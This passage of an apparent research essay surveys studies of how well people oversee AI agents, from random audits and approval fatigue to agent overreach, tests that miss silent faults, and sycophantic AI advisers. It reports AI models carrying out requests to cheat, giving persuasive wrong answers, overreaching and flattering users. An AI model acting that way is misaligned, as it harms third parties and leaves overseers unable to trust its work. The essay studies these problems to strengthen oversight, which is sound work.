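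A lone user is better placed to make random checks on her agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends random audits because agents may otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The designer can open any item in her agent's record without warning, and she can disconnect the agent if she dislikes what she finds. But disconnecting it does not train it to behave better, and penalties for an AI system usually work through training.

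### Random review with an outside judge

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies Becker's reasoning to training two models together, a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that looks for wrong answers. In the basic model, the solver gains from a persuasive wrong answer but loses if the auditor catches it. The auditor earns a reward for each catch, but each audit reduces its reward, and a false alarm reduces it further.

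Harsher penalties for the solver can reduce auditing in this game without reducing misconduct. At the one point where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour, the auditor checks with a probability equal to the solver's gain divided by the penalty. If the gain is 10 and the penalty is 100, it audits 10% of answers. Doubling the penalty lowers this to 5%, but the rate of misconduct stays the same because it depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Training may never settle at this point, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training. The result still shows that a reviewer who rarely finds anything has less and less reason to look.

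Their paper also proposes a protocol that keeps some checks going whatever the auditor does:

1. The solver submits an answer or declines to give one.
2. The auditor flags the answer if it considers it wrong.
3. Every flagged answer goes to an outside judge. Each unflagged answer also goes to the judge with a fixed probability, which a random draw decides after both models have acted and without their seeing the result.

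If the judge rejects an unflagged answer, the solver and the auditor can both lose reward, so the auditor cannot avoid a penalty simply by not flagging answers. Answers that the judge never sees do not count as correct. To estimate overall quality, the trainers give more weight to the unflagged answers that were judged. At a review rate of 5%, each one counts as twenty answers, which makes the estimate unbiased but noisy.

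Random review deters wrong answers only if they are more likely than right ones to end in a bad verdict and the penalty is large enough compared with the gain. Suppose the judge condemns 80% of the wrong answers it sees and 10% of the right ones, and reviews 10% of unflagged answers. If the auditor flags half the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, the penalty must be at least 2.4 times the gain. If the auditor flags nothing, it must be about 14 times the gain. Agarwal and colleagues did not use this protocol in their main experiments. They trained a pair of coding models, using software tests to determine which answers were right, and the share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 29%.

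The judge can be "a human, a debate protocol, or another externally controlled evaluator". For a lone user, the obvious choice is the user herself. She is outside the agent's control, so she could catch its mistakes or deception. But if she also sets the review rate and decides what counts as a bad answer, the protocol does not protect customers whose losses she ignores. Debate would still leave her as the judge, and if she chose a second AI model as the evaluator, she could switch it off.

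The vendor could act as second reviewer for a sample of its users' tasks. It would have authority over the agent, though perhaps not over the user, and it would need access to her records. The designer's client may be a better reviewer. It would be harmed if its customers' addresses leaked, and it could make random code reviews a condition of the contract, which the designer could not cancel without risking the job. But the client also wants the checkout page working, and it would probably have to hire someone who can read code. A person selling a used keyboard from home has no client who could do this.

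### The case against more reviewers

The formulas above treat each reviewer's miss rate as fixed, but people may work less carefully when they know someone else is checking. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an experiment in which students inspected images of circuit boards either alone or after a reliable robot had marked the defects. Of five defects that the robot missed, people working alone found 4.2 on average and people working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups inspected almost the entire surface of the boards, so those working with the robot may have paid less attention to what they looked at.

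Relying on others to check can also be rational. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone suffers if nobody acts, but each person would rather someone else did. As Behavioral Scientist explains, the more people who could step in, the less likely each one is to do so. Suppose checking costs each reviewer $3 and an unchecked fault costs each of them $10. One person alone will always check. With two, each is indifferent between checking and skipping when the other skips 30% of the time, and if both skip at that rate, nobody checks in 9% of cases. With five, nobody checks in about 22%. Campos-Mercade (2020) tested a related model in a laboratory and against data from field experiments. A single person was more likely than a group to produce the moral outcome if most people were moral, but less likely if most were not. A second reviewer may therefore add most where the first is least likely to act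 on a fault.

Extra people can also introduce risks. In *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that additional guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan simulated three of Sagan's mechanisms in *How a System Backfires*. Security got worse when the insider threat grew with the number of guards, and guards who left the work to one another added to the damage. The third mechanism, overcompensation, did not make security worse by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to insiders. Some of Sagan's critics thought he had exaggerated the dangers. The designer faces an insider risk too, because anyone who reviews the shop's live system may also be able to copy its customer records.

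Even so, pairs often do better than individuals. In Cymek's 2024 study, participants searched 320 blurred images for rare target letters. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs who could not see each other's results found 71%. The individual detection rates imply an error correlation below 0.1, so the two inspectors' errors were nearly independent. In a second experiment, the second inspector could see marks that supposedly came from the first. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors, but pairs still found more targets than people working alone.

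Pairs also raised more false alarms. In the first experiment, they averaged 3.0, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. Suppose that 5 of an agent's next 1,000 actions are faulty, and that a reviewer misses 30% of faults and objects to 10% of harmless actions. On average, one reviewer catches 3.5 faults and stops about 100 harmless actions. If a second, independent reviewer can also stop an action, the pair catches 4.55 faults and stops about 189 harmless actions. The second reviewer therefore adds about one catch and 90 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed fault does at least 85 times as much harm as a false alarm, before counting the reviewer's time. If each false alarm cost the designer a dollar, a second reviewer would be worthwhile when a missed fault meant a $1,000 leak, but narrowly not when it meant a mistaken $84 hosting payment.

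## Experiments on one person supervising an agent

The examples above mostly assumed that a reviewer misses 30% of faults. In experiments on people supervising AI agents, participants missed from about 12% to 86%. The experiments differed in the faults, the number of requests people had to answer, and how much they knew about the test, so no single miss rate describes a lone user.

### One dangerous command in a working session

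Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared people with an automated action check. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user to approve each command or, in auto mode, leave the decision to the check. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a coding study for which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

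The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's block rate did not change with session length.

Approval fatigue would produce this decline. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a modelling paper, argues that such fatigue can make a system that asks for approval 500 times a day less safe than one that asks five times. The paper did not test this on people. Anthropic's figures are some evidence that it happens, but each tester met only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Those who got through fifty prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

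Anthropic also counted 800 commands that auto mode blocked but testers approved, and 6 that testers refused but auto mode allowed. The other figures can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both auto mode and the testers, the catch rate would have been 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers added so little mainly because they caught so few dangerous commands. Their errors also overlapped slightly with auto mode's. Both missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 (910 × 116 ÷ 1,053) if their errors had been independent, so the error correlation was about 0.09. Without that overlap, the testers would still have caught only about 16 of auto mode's 116 misses. An independent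 reviewer who missed 30% of dangerous commands would have caught about 81.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, and Anthropic's post does not give the number of harmless commands that either side refused. The testers may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment was worth protecting.

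The programmer Simon Willison accepts that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval, but he points out in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Auto mode may do worse on subtler cases. According to *Shall We Approve?* (2026), Anthropic has reported that it missed 17% of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went further than it should have.

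### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed data from 113 people who did not work in software and who supervised a scripted assistant through a day of email, travel and follow-up messages. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

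Yan compared three ways of giving permission. The first group decided whether to allow each action. In the second, a language model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the user. The third wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
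|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked overall | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the difference from approving every action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

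The rules were weak because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". Most overreach therefore came back to them as a prompt, and they approved two-thirds of it. Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Matt Robb's trouble with Muse had the opposite cause, since he had approved too much in advance by choosing "always allow".

People who had written rules approved more when asked, which is harder to explain. The most cautious may have chosen "never" and so not seen the prompts, but this can't account for the whole difference. Even with every automatic block counted as a refusal, 60% of overreach went ahead in the rules group, compared with 40% among people asked to approve every action. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants what the assistant should do in similar situations. They later approved 24 of the 56 overreach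 actions that they had said it should never take and that reached them as prompts. All three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they stopped.

Yan later added people only to the rules group, so assignment was not fully random. The result was similar among the 94 participants from the original random assignment, where rules blocked 25 points less overreach than approving every action and 19 points less than automated review. The simulated day was short, involved no real accounts or money, and had too few prompts to show what happens after months of answering them.

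### Why people did well in one study and badly in the other

Anthropic's automated check caught far more than people did, but automated review showed no such advantage in Yan's study. Participants there blocked slightly more overreach when they approved every action than when a model reviewed each action first, though the groups were so small that the gap of about six points could easily be chance.

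However, Yan's automated review could only allow an action or send it to the user, and could not block it. The model sent all seven overreach actions to the user, so people in both groups made the final decision on each one. The 53.9% figure therefore measures how often people refused after a model had filtered their prompts.

Blocking every action the model sent to users would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the eleven necessary actions: booking the airport ride, binning a promotional email and deleting a duplicate itinerary. The model might have chosen different actions if it had known they would be blocked rather than passed to users. Even so, the study gives little reason to think that people are better than a model at recognising overreach.

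The bigger difference is between the people in the two studies. Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreach when they saw every action, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants also let through 94% of the necessary actions, so they were not just refusing more of everything.

Wording may be part of the explanation. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", and named the amount, the recipient or the data, but a shell command may give no hint of its effect. *Shall We Approve?* notes that a command's text does not reveal the harm when the harm is in code that the command runs. But Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, so obscure wording probably doesn't explain most of the testers' misses.

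The number of prompts and the instructions also differed. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 before the planted dangerous command appeared. Yan told people that their job was "to make decisions as it acts, like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers had coding to do and did not know that the study was measuring their approvals. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so a participant who missed one soon saw another, whereas each tester saw only one planted command.

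Results from a browser game suggest that instructions and the frequency of threats strongly affect how well people spot them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays in which people approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to look for them. They missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, so people can recognise such a command in its technical form, under time pressure, when they expect one. Players chose to take part and lost points for mistakes, which may also have helped.

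Even these players often missed threats that took more reading to spot. They approved one command 64.7% of the time, although the log above the prompt showed that it would send data to an outside server. The command itself only named a script, and the name sounded routine.

Players' vigilance also led to false alarms, and they blocked 45% of requests to delete a project's old build files, which is usually harmless. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Someone who refused safe commands this often in real work would soon have a good reason to switch the prompts off.

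Finally, the two studies counted different things as mistakes. Almost anyone would consider a dangerous command a mistake, but a user may welcome an action she did not request. Yan's study counted calling the airport to confirm the flight as overreach, and 88% of the people who had to approve or refuse each action allowed it. Excluding that call, the same group refused about 68% of overreach. None of these experiments varied wording, number of prompts, instructions and frequency of threats separately, so it is not yet known how much each contributes.

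### Faults that pass the tests

Approval prompts give a person a few seconds to judge an action. Reviewing finished work allows more time, but people still miss a lot. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had a visible fault that made the automatic tests fail, and a comment in the code explained the problem. In the last two, it had a silent fault, so the code passed the tests but broke one of the task's requirements. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They were warned in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functionality.

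Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a different set of faults could have given a very different average. There is no comparable rate for visible faults, because these made the tests fail and participants could not hand in their code until the tests passed.

Most participants who missed a silent fault did not realise how little they had checked. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 faulty solutions they handed in. They had usually done some checking. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up gym members' charges and refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

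Dissanayake and colleagues traced where each review stopped. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond running the required tests. In 40, they examined a risk that was relevant to the task. In 35, they produced evidence of the fault, and in 30 they recognised it. They fixed 26 faults this way and 2 others. The largest drop, from 65 cases to 40, was between doing any extra check and doing a relevant one. A second reviewer who thinks of different things to test could help most at that point, which is the argument for having a reviewer whose errors are independent of the first reviewer's.

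More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. People who fixed a fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task and those who missed one spent 5.8, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair.

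Feedback may also have helped. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had actually performed, which a lone user rarely gets to see. They fixed 28% of silent faults before seeing these results and 51% afterwards, though practice could explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure may make people more attentive only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 that came after they had completed a task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and participants were no better overall at detecting faults after a visible failure than before one, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

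### When research makes a wrong answer more convincing

More time does not necessarily solve the problem, because people may spend it looking for reasons to agree. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to judge a language model's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each of a question's two possible answers, then revised their estimate after seeing the model's answer. They gave a final judgement after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half also received a list of questions to look into, written by the same model.

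The model was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who accepted every answer without doing the 16 hours of research would have done as well as either group.

Participants became more confident in the model's wrong answers after researching them. They moved further towards the model when it was right than when it was wrong, which shows some judgement. But many treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as support. One found no information that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. The questions were hard for people without training in the subject, and experts judged that when the model's answer was wrong, only 39% of the lines of research it suggested were likely to help.

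In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people could talk to a model before answering four questions each. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people using it were right 69% of the time. People who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that reading both arguments improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong. This is modest support for debate, although the arguments were fixed texts, so neither side could answer the other.

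Recchia and colleagues also offer a less hopeful reading of the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people using a chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and people working alone. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they already knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

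Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the pattern does not show that questioning the model was useless. The pattern was absent on the story questions, where people could not have known the answers beforehand. But if the suggestion is right, some of the benefit came from knowledge participants already had. That part would disappear for someone like the designer when her agent writes code she does not understand.

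### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Some products let the user watch an agent work and step in. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using web pages with dark patterns. These are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing the visitor's data or a page that makes an optional account look compulsory. The 22 participants, who did not know the study was about manipulation, each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent Operator doing eight others. Letting a recording play counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement.

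Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks. Their table shows that people supervising avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone in 10 tasks and less often in 2. In the other 4, everyone avoided it, whether they were supervising or working alone. Averaged across the tasks, people working alone avoided it 72% of the time and people supervising Operator 85% of the time. Each figure for a single task is based on only 10 to 12 people, so one or two of them could change that task's result.

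The study compares people doing tasks with Operator and without it, so it does not directly measure what the person added to the agent. In the first part of the study, Operator worked without a person. It avoided the manipulation in 11 tasks and stopped to ask for confirmation in the other five. With a person watching, avoidance averaged 98% in those 11 tasks but only 54% in the other five. Supervision therefore looked most successful in the tasks where Operator had already avoided the manipulation by itself. People working without Operator did worse on the five harder tasks, at 33%, so stopping to ask may still have helped.

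Some of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. Ending the task avoided the manipulation even if they had not recognised it, but in real life it would also have left them without the purchase or subscription they wanted.

Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. They said they noticed no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product Operator had chosen. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A supervisor who does this is likely to miss whatever the agent misses. Operator was an early agent, and newer ones may fall for different designs, but a person who looks only at what the agent selects would still have this problem.

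### Approvals without consequences

Almost nobody in these experiments faced any consequences from what they approved. The lounge pass in Yan's study cost nothing, Tang and colleagues gave participants fictional personal details, and Anthropic's planted command never ran, so no customer lost any data. Participants in the paid studies also had little to gain from approving an action, beyond finishing sooner.

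This may have made some people careless. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem worth much effort. People might read more closely if their own accounts were at risk. Several of Tang and colleagues' participants did not want an agent to handle their money at all.

Recchia and colleagues did offer some participants in the earlier experiment extra pay for better answers. But that bonus rewarded accuracy, whereas the web designer earns her money by publishing. The experiments measure how attentively and skilfully people review an agent, but not whether self-interest might lead someone to approve a fault she has seen.

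## Experiments on reviewers who gain from the result

Economists often study self-interest with games in which players can earn money by lying. The web designer faces a subtler temptation, to approve code she hasn't read properly. One set of these games is closer to her situation because it let people cheat by giving instructions to a machine.

### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a task in which participants see a die roll and report the number, earning one US cent for each point they report. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which earned an honest reporter 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes earned 60 cents.

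In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or gave instructions to a simple program that reported for them. The share who were honest depended heavily on the form of the instructions.

| Form of instruction | What a cheat had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| None (participants reported the rolls themselves) | Report a false number | About 95% |
| Rules | Tell the program which false number to report for a given roll | About 75% |
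| Training examples | Choose a set of examples in which some reports were higher than the rolls | About 50% |
| Goal | Turn a dial from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to use the program. About half of them did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues think people avoid lying partly because they don't want to see themselves as liars. The dial lets them ask for more money without saying how the program should get it. The 15% figure somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the dial had seven settings and everyone who moved it even one notch from accuracy counted as dishonest. But the pattern also held in the numbers reported.

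Most people give an agent written instructions, so a third experiment is more relevant to a lone user. In it, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a language model. The writers described about 25% of their instructions as asking for cheating, a similar share to the group that set rules. Independent raters put the figure at 40%. There was no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans. Written instructions therefore seem to tempt people less than the dial does, although they can also state only a goal. If the designer writes "get the checkout working tonight", her agent has to decide what to skip, so she may get a shortcut that she didn't ask for or even want.

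These experiments measured what people asked for, not whether they would approve finished work. Participants could gain at most 25 cents by cheating, and the money came out of a research budget. The designer has more to gain, but she also has a client who might find out. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often someone like her would cut corners, though leaving the shortcut unstated could well have a similar effect on her.

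### Agents that carry out dishonest requests

Köbis and colleagues also recruited 975 people to act as agents and paid them to follow the instructions. When told to be honest, people and language models both nearly always complied. When told to cheat as much as possible, many people refused and reported the true rolls, even though this cost them money. Three of the four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) complied 98% of the time, and the fourth, Llama 3.3, complied 79%.

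The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax on participants' earnings. Participants did a sorting task for money, and 35% of the income they declared went to the Red Cross. Hiding income therefore took money from a charity that most participants said they supported. On average, they told human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machine agents to declare 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating. The models carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task.

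An honest assistant can therefore protect third parties without being a formal reviewer. If the designer told an employee to hide a fault from the client, the employee might refuse. An agent that always complied would remove that protection, and perhaps nobody else would ever see the instruction.

Köbis and colleagues tried three warnings to make the models refuse. One said that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity, another that inaccurate die-roll reports are dishonest, and the third that the model was "not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances". They put each warning either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's message.

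In the die-roll task, GPT-4 usually refused after any of the six combinations. The other three models still usually complied, except when the explicit ban came at the end of the user's message. That combination was also the most effective in the tax task, but there the other warnings in the user's message made every model except Llama behave mostly honestly too.

The explicit ban is hard to use widely because someone has to foresee the particular kind of cheating and add the ban to the user's message. A vendor could add the ban automatically, but a person running an agent on her own machine could delete it. Vendors have since replaced all four models, so these results don't show how often current agents refuse.

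### Judging one's own argument

People can be poor judges of their own work even when no money is involved. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, asked people to solve five logic problems and explain their answers. Participants then saw each problem again with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from someone else, and could change their answers.

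For one problem, the answer and explanation presented as another person's were the participant's own, and the screen misstated the participant's first answer. Of 237 people in the first experiment, about half said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. Among the rest, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

A second experiment, with 174 people, found similar rejection rates of 69% and 43%. Participants also had to give a quick answer first, and then an argument for it. Having to give an argument did little to expose mistakes. Participants changed 17% of their wrong answers and 13% of their right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

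These experiments changed two things at once. Participants thought that someone else had written the argument and that their own answer had been different. They may have been critical mainly because they disagreed with the conclusion. Trouche and colleagues interpret the results similarly, since earlier research found that people are also lenient towards others' arguments when they agree with the conclusion.

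That matters for a lone user because she did not write her agent's code, but she wants to believe its report that the checkout page works, which puts her in the position of someone who already agrees. If people were lenient only towards their own work, she might review the code quite strictly. When she reviews the permissions she chose and the instructions she wrote, she is both the author and someone who already agrees.

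The extra criticism also led people to reject many of their own correct arguments. Participants earned a flat fee of about 70 cents, so the experiments did not test how a financial stake affects a verdict.

### Advisers that take the user's side

The designer could ask an AI model for a second opinion, but the model may be sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users, flatters them or validates their actions more than is warranted. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

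The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with a model that did one or the other. All three used seven-point scales to measure how far participants thought they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

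| | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of support on feeling in the right | +2.04 points | +1.53 points | +1.04 points |
| Effect of support on willingness to repair | −1.45 points | −1.03 points | −0.49 points |

Each figure is the difference between people who received support and people who received criticism. There was no neutral group, partly because participants often read neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, not from support making them more certain. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, not whether they later made peace.

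Participants trusted the supportive model more, by 6 to 9% depending on the measure, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its reply influenced them just as much. So labeling the designer's second opinion as AI-generated might not make her discount it.

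The supportive replies were also less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view. If the designer asked whether to publish, a reply that addressed only her deadline would similarly leave out the shop's customers. The comparison is limited because a test can show whether a file is open to the public, while whether someone should apologise is a matter of judgement.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

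A second opinion is informative only if it would have been different had the user been wrong. Suppose the designer thinks there is an 80% chance that her code is safe. A competent friend would approve 95% of safe code and 30% of unsafe code. If he approves hers, the chance that it is safe rises to about 93%. An adviser that approves 95% of both safe and unsafe code leaves the chance at 80%, but she will feel about 93% sure if she trusts it as much as she trusts her friend.

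An adviser can mislead her this way without saying anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models a user who has a hypothesis and an AI that chooses examples to fit it. Each example may be accurate, but a user who takes them for a fair sample becomes more certain without good reason. If the designer asked whether the checkout page was ready, such an AI might list every test that had passed and leave out the tests nobody had run.

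However, people may learn something from a sycophantic adviser if they allow for its bias. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) studied 1,500 participants across 30 decision problems. The AI advice was sycophantic, but it still brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that users learn from the advice and, on average, correct for its sycophancy. This is compatible with the findings of Cheng and colleagues, who compared supportive replies with critical ones rather than with no advice. Agreeable advice may be better than none but still much worse than an honest objection.

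The designer might not choose the adviser that objects, though. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an AI with an objective persona lower than the ordinary version on both satisfaction (an average of 3.76, compared with 4.41) and trust (3.73, compared with 4.26).

Agreeable advisers may also weaken people's preference for advice from friends, who might have disagreed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an AI for three weeks or had no AI. People generally preferred advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with a sycophantic AI than with a neutral one. The change seemed to come from feeling understood, not from becoming more certain. The effect is small and concerns personal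 advice, not technical review.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

Since 1996, the most polluting industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly pollution report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and some could buy a report for less than the measurements would cost. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial of a different system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

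The trial covered 473 plants and assigned about half of them at random to the new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning. These repeat visits are known as back-checks.
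- In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for one air pollutant, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%, to roughly 5% of all readings.

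Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new system. Each firm had the same training and equipment under both, so skill can't easily explain the difference. This is strong evidence that a competent reviewer's verdict can depend on who chooses and pays the reviewer.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants under the old system accounted for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. It also came mostly from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

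### Which parts of the reform mattered

The trial tested the four changes together, and Duflo and colleagues say it cannot show how much each one contributed. There is some weaker evidence about the individual changes.

| Change | Evidence for its separate effect |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | None. Duflo and colleagues argue that without it, auditors would still gain business by being lenient. |
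| Fixed fee from a central pool | None. They doubt that higher pay alone would do much, since auditors could keep the money and go on misreporting. |
| Back-checks | Tentative. At plants under the old system, audit firms reported more accurately after a recent back-check on one of their clients. |
| Pay for accuracy | Suggestive. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when this pay began, after falling during the first year. |

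The jump in the second year is consistent with auditors responding to the new pay. But nobody randomly chose which auditors would get it, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

### Hiring one's own auditor

If the designer hired a freelance security reviewer, she would choose the reviewer, pay the fee and decide whether to rehire them, as in Gujarat's old system. The trial suggests that this could make even a skilled reviewer lenient. The same might be true of an AI reviewer she picked herself. In a further study by Köbis and colleagues, participants chose an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports and preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine.

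She could copy one part of the reform by paying the reviewer a fixed fee in advance, whatever the verdict. She could also ask her client to choose the reviewer. But someone else would have to run the random assignment and back-checks. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could have a plant's electricity cut off, whereas a freelancer who found the exposed file would report it only to her. The trial does not show that honest reports change behaviour when the person responsible can ignore them.

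Cost is another obstacle. The reform's fixed fee was about $900 per plant each year, which might be reasonable for a textile factory but not for a routine repair to a website.

None of these experiments put someone in the designer's exact position, reading an agent's finished work and earning money by approving it. A direct test could give two groups the same faulty code, paying one group only if they approved it and the other a flat fee. Any loss caused by the fault would fall on a stranger. If reviewers who noticed the fault approved the code more often when their pay depended on it, that would be evidence of self-interest and not just inattention.

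## Usage records, user reports and incidents

In experiments, researchers plant the faults, so they can count the ones people miss. In real use, people have their own money and projects at stake, but nobody knows how many of the actions they approve are faulty. Logs, user reports and incident reports provide some evidence, although each source leaves out different people and failures.

### What Claude Code users approve

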